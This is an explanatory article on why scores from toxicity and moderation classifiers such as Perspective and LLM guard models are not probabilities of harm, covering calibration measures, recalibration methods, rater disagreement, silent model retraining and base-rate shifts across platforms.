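# Why moderation classifier scores are not probabilities of harm

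## Scores, probabilities and calibration

A moderation classifier is a program that reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for a category such as "toxic" or "unsafe". Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and companies that run AI chatbots use these programs to sort more text than their staff could read. Some classifiers, called guard models, are themselves language models trained to label another model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An operator picks a threshold and blocks, hides or flags any text that scores above it.

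Because scores run from 0 to 1, people readily take them for probabilities, often of harm. *Logistic regression*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, treats a classifier's output as a probability: if a spam filter outputs 0.932, "this implies a 93.2% probability that the email is spam". By contrast, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) excludes commercial moderation services from its tests because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". One has to measure whether a given score can be read as a probability. Even if it can, it gives the probability of a label, not the probability that somebody comes to harm.

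### What a score of 0.8 could mean

A toxicity score of 0.8 for a comment under a news article may show only that the comment ranks above one with 0.7, with no meaning attached to the size of the gap. Ranking is enough for some purposes. *Bandits for Online Calibration*, a workshop paper about moderation at Meta, describes a system that combines many risk models into a single ranking score for human review. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which compares seven toxicity classifiers, also uses only the order of scores in one of its tests. If the reference labels mark 10% of comments as toxic, each classifier flags the 10% it scores highest, whatever their actual scores.

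The 0.8 might instead mean that eight readers in ten would object. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity classifier Perspective, has described its scores in roughly this way. According to a passage of its documentation quoted in a question on GitHub, the score indicates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as having the attribute. The 0.8 might also be the chance that a reviewer applying the platform's written policy would find that the comment breaks a rule and take it down, or the chance that the comment gets someone hurt.

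A reader's objection and a reviewer's finding are both content labels, which are judgments by annotators or under a policy that a text belongs to a category. A harm event is something that happens or does not happen in the world, described precisely enough to check, such as the target of an insulting comment closing their account within a month. The two are easy to confuse. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one "likely to make someone leave a discussion", which mentions an event, but an annotator who applies the definition judges the wording without observing whether anyone leaves.

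When Meta decides which posts its reviewers should see first, it considers how likely a post is to lead to harm, online or offline, separately from how likely it is to violate policy. The two likelihoods can differ a good deal. A slur traded between friends may break a rule without hurting anyone, and a courteous post that gives out a stranger's home address could be dangerous yet score near zero for toxicity. A classifier trained only on labels cannot convert a likelihood of violation into a likelihood of harm. That requires separate evidence of how often such texts precede harm, which Bayesian estimates of harm are meant to supply.

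Content labels are also uncertain because raters often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants called 53% of a set of comments "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic and 8% very or extremely toxic, and they disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments. A comment can score high even when raters are split. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a commercial model whose vendor advertises calibrated probabilities, using a public collection that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. On ordinary traffic, when the model gave a comment a score of 0.97, an average of 49% of raters called it toxic. One sarcastic comment scored 0.96, but 30% of its raters had found it toxic. Yadav cautions that an even split among raters reflects a dispute over values, "not a 50% chance of an objectively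 wrong action".

### How a classifier produces its score

A neural network that classifies text ends in a raw output called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. If *z* is the logit, the sigmoid function turns it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of −3 to 0.047, 0 to 0.5, 1 to 0.731, 3 to 0.953 and 7 to 0.999. Our comment's score of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of about 1.39. The function maps any logit to a number between 0 and 1, even one from a network with random weights, so falling in that range is not evidence that a score is a probability.

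Guard models calculate their scores slightly differently. A language model computes a logit for every word or word fragment that could come next. As Liu and colleagues describe, the score comes from applying the softmax function to the logits of the label words alone, for instance "safe" and "unsafe". Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two labels, this gives the same result as applying a sigmoid to the difference between the logits. For example, logits of 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give an "unsafe" score of about 0.95.

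Training could give the scores a probabilistic meaning. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower a penalty, the log loss, on examples that people have marked 1 (has the label) or 0 (does not). The penalty is −log(score) for an example marked 1 and −log(1 − score) for an example marked 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores would therefore equal those probabilities.

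Real training sets are finite, and a large network can learn to classify nearly every example in one correctly. The loss can still fall after that, because raising the score for the correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty on that example from 0.105 to 0.010. Further training therefore drives scores toward 0 and 1. The network makes more mistakes on new texts than on its training set, but its scores stay just as extreme, so it is overconfident.

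Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known. They compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same 100-class task. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.53 percentage points, compared with 4.85 for the older one. During one stretch of training, a variant of the newer network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on those images got worse. Deeper and wider networks had larger gaps, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation. For text classifiers, the gap was 8.02 points on one set of news articles and 0.85 on another. Temperature scaling, a correction with a single parameter, reduced the 110-layer network's gap to 1.26 points.

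Neural networks tend to be overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident on data similar to their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. An operator therefore cannot tell from a classifier's age and size whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

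### Measuring calibration

Scores are calibrated if, for every *p*, a fraction *p* of the items that score *p* have the label. For example, 80% of the comments that score 0.8 should be toxic by whatever standard the labels follow. Calibration depends on the items being scored as well as the classifier, so scores that are calibrated on one platform may not be on another where toxic comments are rarer.

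The calibration curve shows the observed frequency of the label at each score. As scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains, the curve is drawn by sorting items into bins of similar score and plotting each bin's average score against the fraction of its items that have the label. The curve for calibrated scores lies on the diagonal.

Take a stream of 1,000 comments, and a classifier crude enough to return only two scores:

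| Comments | Score | With the label | Observed frequency | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The scores are exactly right at 0.05, but at 0.9 the curve is 30 points below the diagonal, so anyone who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of the label expects 10 mistakes per 100 flagged comments and gets 40.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve in one number. It uses confidence in the predicted class, so a toxicity score of 0.05 counts as confidence of 0.95 in "not toxic". ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of items. Here that gives 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03. This is a good result by the usual standard; Liu and colleagues regard values above 0.10 as poor. Yet every comment the classifier would flag has a score 30 points too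 high. ECE is still low because the harmless majority, which has no gap, gets 90% of the weight, and moderation streams usually consist mostly of harmless text.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as moderators and found expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model's error was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged too many items with high confidence. Of the models ranked, OLMo had the lowest overall ECE but missed more harmful content than any other. ECE can also hide errors, because scores that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore reports the Brier score alongside ECE.

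The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Among the 100 comments at 0.9, the 60 with the label contribute 0.01 each and the other 40 contribute 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. If the classifier had given them all 0.6, the average would have been 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is due to miscalibration (the 0.30 gap, squared). The remaining 0.24 arises because the classifier gave the same score to comments with and without the label. Since the Brier score adds these two parts together, a classifier can be worse calibrated than another and still have a lower Brier score if it separates the classes better, as the scikit-learn documentation warns.

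All these measures also depend on whose verdict counts as the label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial data set with one group of items on which annotators split 70 to 30. A majority vote erases that split by giving every item in the group the same label. Adjusting a classifier's scores to fit the majority labels cut its ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. A score of 0.99 can therefore predict the majority's verdict accurately while being a bad estimate of how many readers object.

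### Ranking quality and the choice of threshold

The score and the decision to act on it are separate. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. In the comment example, the classifier flags 100 comments at a threshold of 0.5. Precision, the share of flagged comments that truly have the label, is 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that get flagged, is 40 out of 895, or 4.5%. That sounds far more reassuring than 60% precision, though both figures reflect the same 40 mistakes. The base rate, the share of all comments that have the label, is 10.5%.

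Precision and the false-positive rate change with the threshold. To judge a classifier across all thresholds, researchers plot the share of labelled items it catches against its false-positive rate and measure the area under this ROC curve (AUC). Google explains that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen item with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen item without it. The AUC in the example is 0.76, counting ties as half.

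Squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.05 into 0.0025. The order doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.76, and a threshold of 0.5 still flags the same 100 comments. The calibration gap at the top shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, but a new gap of 0.0475 opens at the bottom, and ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.064. If the scores had been calibrated to begin with, squaring would have made them miscalibrated. Comments at 0.8 would move to 0.64, although 80% of them would still have the label. Conversely, a classifier that gives all 1,000 comments a score of 0.105 is perfectly calibrated on this stream but can't separate comments that have the label from those that don't.

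The same separation appears in a scikit-learn example, where a naive Bayes classifier ranks items slightly better than logistic regression (AUC of 0.940 against 0.937) but has a clearly worse Brier score (0.118 against 0.099). Recalibration, which adjusts a finished classifier's scores to match observed frequencies, lowers the naive Bayes Brier score to 0.098 and barely changes the AUC. Yet according to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), standard evaluations of toxicity classifiers concentrate on ranking and treat calibration as a separate concern.

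Some operators set the threshold by trying several values on a labelled sample of their own traffic and counting the mistakes at each. They need only a good ranking, so miscalibration is harmless to them. Calibration matters when an operator treats the score as a probability. If leaving a toxic comment up is five times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, the policy with the least expected harm is to remove every comment whose probability of being toxic exceeds 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17. In the model that Yadav audited, a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a probability of only 0.24, using the raters' share as the probability. An operator who applied the 0.17 rule to the raw scores would probably remove far more comments than that weighting justifies.

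Researchers also reuse thresholds from one classifier on another. *"You" Is Not Toxic* applies a cutoff of 0.6 to two versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, because earlier researchers had used 0.6 for Perspective. Using a sigmoid does not ensure that a score of 0.6 means the same thing in Detoxify as in Perspective.

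## Perspective's toxicity score tested on election tweets

For most of a decade, Perspective was the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and offered it free, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw also stated plainly what the score meant, so outsiders could check this claim with their own annotators.

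### What Jigsaw said the score meant

The documentation quoted on GitHub calls the score a probability. It gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8, meaning that 8 in 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. This matches how Jigsaw prepared its training labels. According to ModsysML's *Google*, an integration guide that reproduces parts of Jigsaw's documentation, 3 to 10 paid raters tagged each comment, and the label was the share who tagged it as toxic (0.6 if 6 out of 10 did).

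Jigsaw did not describe the score consistently, though. An archived version of the Perspective API home page describes it as the likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic. Taken literally, that likelihood would be close to 1 for many comments, because a large enough audience usually includes somebody who objects. An early page by Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, describes a score based on similarity to comments that people had called toxic, which suggests a ranking more than a probability. The same page advises against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

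Many researchers adopted the 8-in-10 reading. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) says that a score of 0.8 means about 80% of users would judge the content toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave a reason for treating the score as a probability in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text. They wrote that Jigsaw had calibrated the score with isotonic regression, a method that adjusts scores while keeping them in order. They also compared Perspective's toxic/non-toxic verdicts with their own judgments of 100 web documents and found 88% agreement, but this did not test calibration.

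Jigsaw never published the full details of this normalization. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, thought its main purpose was to keep 0.8 useful as a threshold while Jigsaw updated the underlying models. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's technical documentation describes normalizing the scores against a data set in which half the comments were toxic. In that data set, 80% of comments scoring 0.8 may well have been toxic. On a real platform, where toxic comments are much rarer, the same score would overstate the probability that a comment is toxic. So Gehman and colleagues, who say Jigsaw calibrated the score, and Hartmann and colleagues, who call it uncalibrated for any real use, could both be right.

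Calibrating on a data set sorted into toxic and non-toxic comments also doesn't quite match Jigsaw's 8-in-10 example. In that example, a score of 0.8 means that 8 in 10 readers would object to a comment. After calibration, it means that 80% of the comments with that score belong in the toxic group.

### Two thousand tweets and ten annotators

Vidgen and colleagues collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to 2,620 candidates in the run-up to the UK's 2017 general election. They scored every tweet with Perspective and with a hate-speech classifier that Davidson and colleagues released in 2017. For each classifier, they divided the score range from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals of 0.05 and drew 50 tweets from each interval, which gave two samples of 1,000 tweets.

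Five annotators labelled the Perspective sample for toxicity, and five others labelled the Davidson sample for hate. All ten had spent at least six weeks labelling hateful content for other projects and received two more weeks of training. They saw the tweets in random order, without the scores, and used definitions from the classifiers' creators. For Perspective, this was only Jigsaw's one-sentence public definition of toxicity. A tweet counted as toxic if at least three of the five annotators labelled it toxic.

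Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899 against 0.745 for the Davidson classifier, but its scores were far too high as probabilities of toxicity. Among tweets that scored about 0.7, the estimated probability was only 0.2. The Davidson classifier's calibration curve never rose above 0.4, so annotators were more likely than not to judge even a tweet with the highest possible score free of hate. Vidgen and colleagues suspect that the cause was its training data, which its creators had gathered by searching for keywords. They think people abusing British candidates probably used other words.

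Part of Perspective's gap may come from the definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away, while Jigsaw's instructions let its raters tag a comment that met either condition. Annotators who follow the public definition should therefore tag fewer comments than Jigsaw's raters did. Vidgen and colleagues could not separate this effect from model errors. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, since the public definition is the one that users of the score could read.

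### Fitting the calibration curve

Vidgen and colleagues estimated the calibration curve in two ways. Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency of the label never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the items by score and starts by treating each label, 0 or 1, as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it pools the two and replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the sequence no longer falls anywhere. Here is the result for eight invented tweets:

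| Score | Label (1 = toxic) | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The toxic tweet scored 0.3 comes before a harmless one scored 0.4, so the algorithm pools them and gives both their average, 0.5. That average is still higher than the next tweet's label of 0, so the tweet scored 0.5 joins the pool and the average drops to 0.33. The tweets scored 0.6 and 0.7 form another pool. The result has the lowest Brier score of any non-decreasing function on these eight tweets. It is a step function, so many different scores map to the same probability. ZeroEntropy's *Isotonic Regression* warns that the method overfits at the ends of the range, and here a single toxic tweet scored 0.8 has produced a probability of 100%.

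The other method fits a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end. It is Bayesian and starts with a prior that favours no particular shape. Each candidate curve implies a probability for the annotators' labels, which is the product of the curve's height at each toxic tweet's score and 1 minus its height at each harmless tweet's score. Suppose that 10 of 50 tweets with scores near 0.7 are toxic. A curve with a height of 0.2 at that point makes those labels about 400 billion times as probable as a curve with a height of 0.7, which would be the height if the raw scores were right. But it makes them only 1.4 times as probable as a curve with a height of 0.25.

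A program called Stan samples many curves in proportion to how well they fit the prior and the labels together. If the curves lie close together at some score, the data give a precise estimate of the probability there. In the election sample, the curves were close together at low scores, where the annotators found almost nothing toxic, and more spread out between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed more. The uncertainty shrank as Vidgen and colleagues added labels, but more slowly as they approached 1,000.

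The step-shaped curve from isotonic regression lay within the spline's range of uncertainty, so the choice of method made little difference here. Vidgen and colleagues preferred the spline because it is smooth and provides that range, though isotonic regression runs faster. Neither method can correct a poor ranking, because neither curve falls as the score rises. If a harmless tweet outscores a toxic one, it will get an equal or higher probability.

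The result also shows the limits of Gehman and colleagues' argument, since Jigsaw had already applied isotonic regression to Perspective. Jigsaw fitted its curve to a balanced set labeled by its own raters, and the curve didn't hold for tweets about British politicians labeled by different annotators.

### The effect of sampling evenly across scores

Vidgen and colleagues tested the new curve by fitting it to 80% of the labelled tweets and applying it to the other 20%. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06, which they call a vast improvement, but much of the drop is due to the sampling.

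Because the sample included 50 tweets from every step, about 300 of the 1,000 scored above 0.7. High scores are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received 3,700 tweets during the period, of which 10 scored above 0.7. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three. Sampling evenly was a sensible way to learn the shape of the curve, because it provides enough tweets at every score. It doesn't distort the curve, since the share of toxic tweets among those scoring 0.7 doesn't depend on how many are drawn. But it does affect the Brier score, which is an average over the whole sample. A harmless tweet adds 0.49 to the total if it scores 0.7 and only 0.0025 if it scores 0.05, so a sample with many high-scoring harmless tweets makes the raw scores look much worse than they would on ordinary traffic.

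In a hypothetical stream of 1,000 tweets, 990 are harmless and score 0.05, while 10 score 0.7 and 2 of those are toxic. The miscalibration at 0.7 is as bad as in the election sample, yet the raw Brier score is only 0.0066, and perfect recalibration lowers it to 0.0016. The fall from 0.25 to 0.06 would therefore greatly overstate the benefit to expect on live traffic.

Even within the sample, much of the gain could have come from lowering all the scores. The annotator who found the most toxicity tagged 103 of 1,000 tweets. If a tenth of the held-out tweets were toxic, giving each a score of 0.1 would produce a Brier score of 0.09 without using the text. The test also used only about 200 tweets from the same weeks and the same annotators, so it can't show whether the curve would work for another election. The AUC figures come from the even samples and could differ on the full stream.

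For social scientists, recalibrating the scores mattered most when data were scarce. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the number of tweets to Lewis counted as toxic from ten to two and changed when he appeared to receive abuse. Researchers don't need a threshold with recalibrated probabilities because they can add them up to estimate the number of toxic tweets (50 tweets at 0.2 should include about 10 toxic ones). Adding up the raw scores would overestimate that number. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 and recalibrated probabilities produced much the same pattern over time.

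### Majority votes and shares of readers

Jigsaw's example concerned the share of readers who object, but Vidgen and colleagues calibrated against a majority vote. This difference can't explain why Perspective's scores looked too high. If 70% of readers find a tweet toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen readers will call it toxic about 84% of the time. A score that matched the share perfectly would look too low at 0.7 when judged against majority votes. If 20% of the tweets scored 0.7 had a toxic majority, the average share of annotators who objected could be at most 52%, which would require all five to object to those tweets and two of the five to object to every other one. Vidgen and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each annotator, and all five curves lay substantially below Perspective's scores.

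The five annotators disagreed a great deal. Of the same 1,000 tweets, one tagged 12 as toxic and another tagged 103. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All five were university-educated Europeans between 18 and 30, so a panel from the general public might well have produced a different curve.

A much larger survey points the same way as the election tweets. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". Their accuracy figures imply these frequencies:

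| Perspective score | Comments counted as toxic |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 51% |

The frequency rises with the score, as it should for a useful ranking, but stays far below it in the upper half of the range. For example, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though no rater found it toxic. The table would look different if "slightly toxic" had counted as toxic, and recalibration cannot settle whether it should.

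The curve would also look different with other raters. Holding other traits constant, the odds that a participant called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content. If half of one group calls a comment toxic, odds 1.64 times as high mean that 62% of the other group does, so one curve can't be right for both. The researchers also looked for the threshold that best separated the comments each participant did and did not want to see. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with a shared threshold to 0.68 with personal ones, although some of that gain is probably overfitting, since each person had rated only 20 comments. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. The best grouping, by age, reached 0.44.

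*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual calibration measures break down when people disagree about the right answer. The paper uses a data set in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The data set's creators had picked items that split earlier annotators. Baan and colleagues imagined an ideal classifier that outputs the exact share of votes for each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is about 75% because people disagree. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained on the task.

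Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, which is near-perfect calibration by that measure. Baan and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the actual split of votes on each item, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of very bad estimates, but it also made some exactly correct ones less accurate.

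Their alternative is to compare scores directly with the split of votes. This needs many annotators per item. Both toxicity studies used five, which allows only crude estimates in steps of 20 percentage points. The right target depends on what an operator wants to know. A newspaper that removes comments when its moderators find that they break its rules should calibrate against the moderators' decisions, even if readers are divided. A forum that wants to hide comments most of its members would find offensive needs an estimate of the share who object, which a curve fitted to majority labels won't provide.

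### German tweets

A single curve doesn't work for every language either. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions. The German originals typically scored 0.085 higher. Italian tweets put through the same process showed almost no change, which makes it less likely that translation had simply softened the language. The gap widened at high scores, so with a threshold of 0.7 an operator would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in translation.

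A few values, identical to eight decimal places, also accounted for more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Isotonic regression can produce repeated values like these because it maps a range of raw scores to a single value. That is only a guess about the cause, because Nogara and colleagues had no access to the model and could not explain the repetition.

### Silent retraining and the shutdown

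A recalibration curve works only as long as the classifier stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, found that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering versions or publishing a changelog. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it could not cover all of them there. Hartmann and colleagues accept that updates were justified, because language changes and a toxicity classifier has to learn new slurs, but they object that users couldn't tell which model had produced a score or ask for an older one.

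In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues rescored the texts that Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, but only 5,228 were left in the top quarter after rescoring. Because the texts had not changed, a curve fitted to convert the 2020 scores to probabilities would have given wrong results in 2023.

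Some of that fall would have happened with any new model. Gehman and colleagues selected the high-scoring sentences using the old model's scores, so the selection included many of its overestimates, which a model with different errors would tend to score lower. Old and new scores still can't be compared directly. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, had stored scores from different dates together. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of its 37 models, 13 models' toxicity figures changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd. OpenAI's moderation endpoint poses a similar risk because the model behind its "latest" label may change, as Hartmann and colleagues note.

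Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and says it will not offer direct help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions, the instructions to raters and the remaining score distributions. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public data sets. Researchers can still fit calibration curves to those scores where the texts are available and have labels. After the shutdown, they won't be able to check whether such a curve holds on another platform, because they won't be able to score new samples from it.

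## Toxic comments on three platforms and the effect of base rates

Fitting a calibration curve takes hundreds or thousands of human labels, so researchers would like to reuse the curve on later comments. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) identify the assumptions that reuse requires. They calibrated Perspective on comments from August 2021 and estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories for every week of 2022. Their figures were 7.75% for Reddit, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 12.93% for YouTube. All three depend on an assumption about what stayed the same after August 2021, and a different assumption reverses the order of Reddit and Twitter/X for part of the year.

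### One month of labels and a year of estimates

Each day the researchers collected the 1,000 links with the most engagement on Facebook and the 1,000 with the most on Twitter. They kept the hard news, such as politics and economics, and gathered comments about those stories from all three platforms. For each story they took the same number of comments from each platform, so a controversial story with more commenters on YouTube could not by itself make YouTube seem more toxic. The 2022 data covered 15,564 stories, with 4,000 to 6,000 comments per platform on an average day. The estimates therefore describe comments about news, not the platforms as a whole. They also exclude comments that Reddit's moderators had removed, which may partly explain why Reddit's estimate was the lowest.

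To get labels, Wu and Resnick sampled about 1,150 comments from August on each platform, drawing more from some ranges of Perspective scores than others. Five American crowdworkers who had passed a short test judged each comment by Perspective's public definition of toxicity, and the majority judgment became the label. Wu and Resnick then fitted a calibration curve for each platform using Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a sigmoid function with two adjustable parameters.

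All the curves lay entirely below the diagonal. On all three platforms, a comment that scored 0.5 had less than a 50% chance of being labeled toxic, though the chance was highest on YouTube. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities greatly overestimated the number of toxic comments on each platform.

In May 2022, Perspective suddenly began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick treated the new version as a second classifier and used the same August labels to fit new curves for it. Because the scores had dropped, a given score now corresponded to a higher probability.

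### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A difference in base rates is enough to make calibration curves differ between platforms. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a comment with a certain score is toxic:

P(toxic | score) / P(harmless | score) = [P(score | toxic) / P(score | harmless)] × [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

The first bracket describes how much more often toxic comments get this score than harmless ones do. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the score. Suppose that toxic comments on a new platform resemble those on the old one, and harmless comments do too, so that only the proportions differ. This is label shift. The first bracket is then the same on both platforms, and it cancels when one divides the new platform's equation by the old one's:

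new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

On a data set in which half the comments are toxic, a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the prior odds are 1. On a platform where 1% of comments are toxic, the prior odds are 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The same score from the same classifier then corresponds to odds of 9/99 = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.091/1.091, or about 0.083. About 11 in 12 comments with that score on this platform are not toxic.

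| Calibrated probability at a 50% base rate | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The drop is larger for rarer labels, so it is largest for the very rare kinds of misuse that AI companies try to block.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the same correction for any number of classes. They considered medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on such a study overstates the risk to an ordinary patient. Perspective's scores have a similar problem because Jigsaw's data set is half toxic.

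The formula can also be used to check whether the base rate is the whole problem. Label shift multiplies the odds by the same factor at every score. If Perspective's scores were calibrated on the balanced set, that factor should be constant across the survey of 17,280 Americans described earlier. Calculated from the midpoint of each score range, however, the factor is about 0.39 for scores below 0.1, 0.22 for scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.05 for scores above 0.9. A lower base rate alone can't produce that pattern, so the comments themselves or the raters' standard of toxicity must have differed as well.

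The Reddit and YouTube curves at least differ in the expected direction. The base rate is 7.75% on Reddit and 12.93% on YouTube, so label shift would multiply the odds by about 1.8, turning a probability of 0.30 on Reddit into 0.43 on YouTube. YouTube's curve was higher at 0.5, though a difference in vocabulary could have the same effect.

### What can stay fixed when the base rate changes

The label-shift formula assumes that the distribution of scores within each class (the class-conditional density) stays fixed. The alternative assumption is that the calibration curve stays fixed, so a comment scoring 0.9 is as likely to be toxic in December as in August.

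The choice makes a large difference even in the simple stream of 1,000 comments from the calibration example. In that stream, 60 of the 100 comments that scored 0.9 were toxic, as were 45 of the 900 that scored 0.05. Suppose that a month later, 200 of 1,000 unlabelled comments score 0.9. If the calibration curve is fixed, 60% of the 200 and 5% of the other 800 are toxic, for a total of 160. If the densities are fixed, 57% of toxic comments and 4.5% of harmless ones still score 0.9. For 200 comments to score 0.9, the base rate must then be 29.5%, which means about 295 toxic comments.

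| | First month | Second month, fixed curve | Second month, fixed densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that score 0.9 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Toxic share at 0.9 | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| Toxic share at 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| Toxic comments that score 0.9 | 57% | 75% | 57% |
| Harmless comments that score 0.9 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Base rate | 10.5% | 16% | 29.5% |

The two assumptions can't both be true once the base rate has changed. If the densities stay fixed, a new base rate multiplies the odds at every score by a factor other than 1 (about 3.6 in this example), so the curve has to move. If the curve doesn't move, the densities must have changed, as the third column shows. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) conclude in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that, in general, no classifier can be well calibrated on two samples that differ by label shift. The exception is a classifier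 that separates the classes perfectly, because its calibrated probabilities are all 0 or 1 and multiplying the odds doesn't change them.

The two assumptions also put different limits on the estimate. With a fixed curve, the estimate in this example always stays between 5% and 60%. With fixed densities, it reaches 100% once 57% of comments score 0.9 and falls to zero if fewer than 4.5% do. According to Wu and Resnick, a fixed curve tends to damp changes in the scores, while fixed densities tend to amplify them.

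### Causal reasons for each assumption

Fixed densities make sense when the label causes the evidence. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of diseases, which cause symptoms. More people have flu in January than in July, but flu produces much the same symptoms in both months. Wu and Resnick's example is a buyer who decides whether to recommend a product and then writes a review to match.

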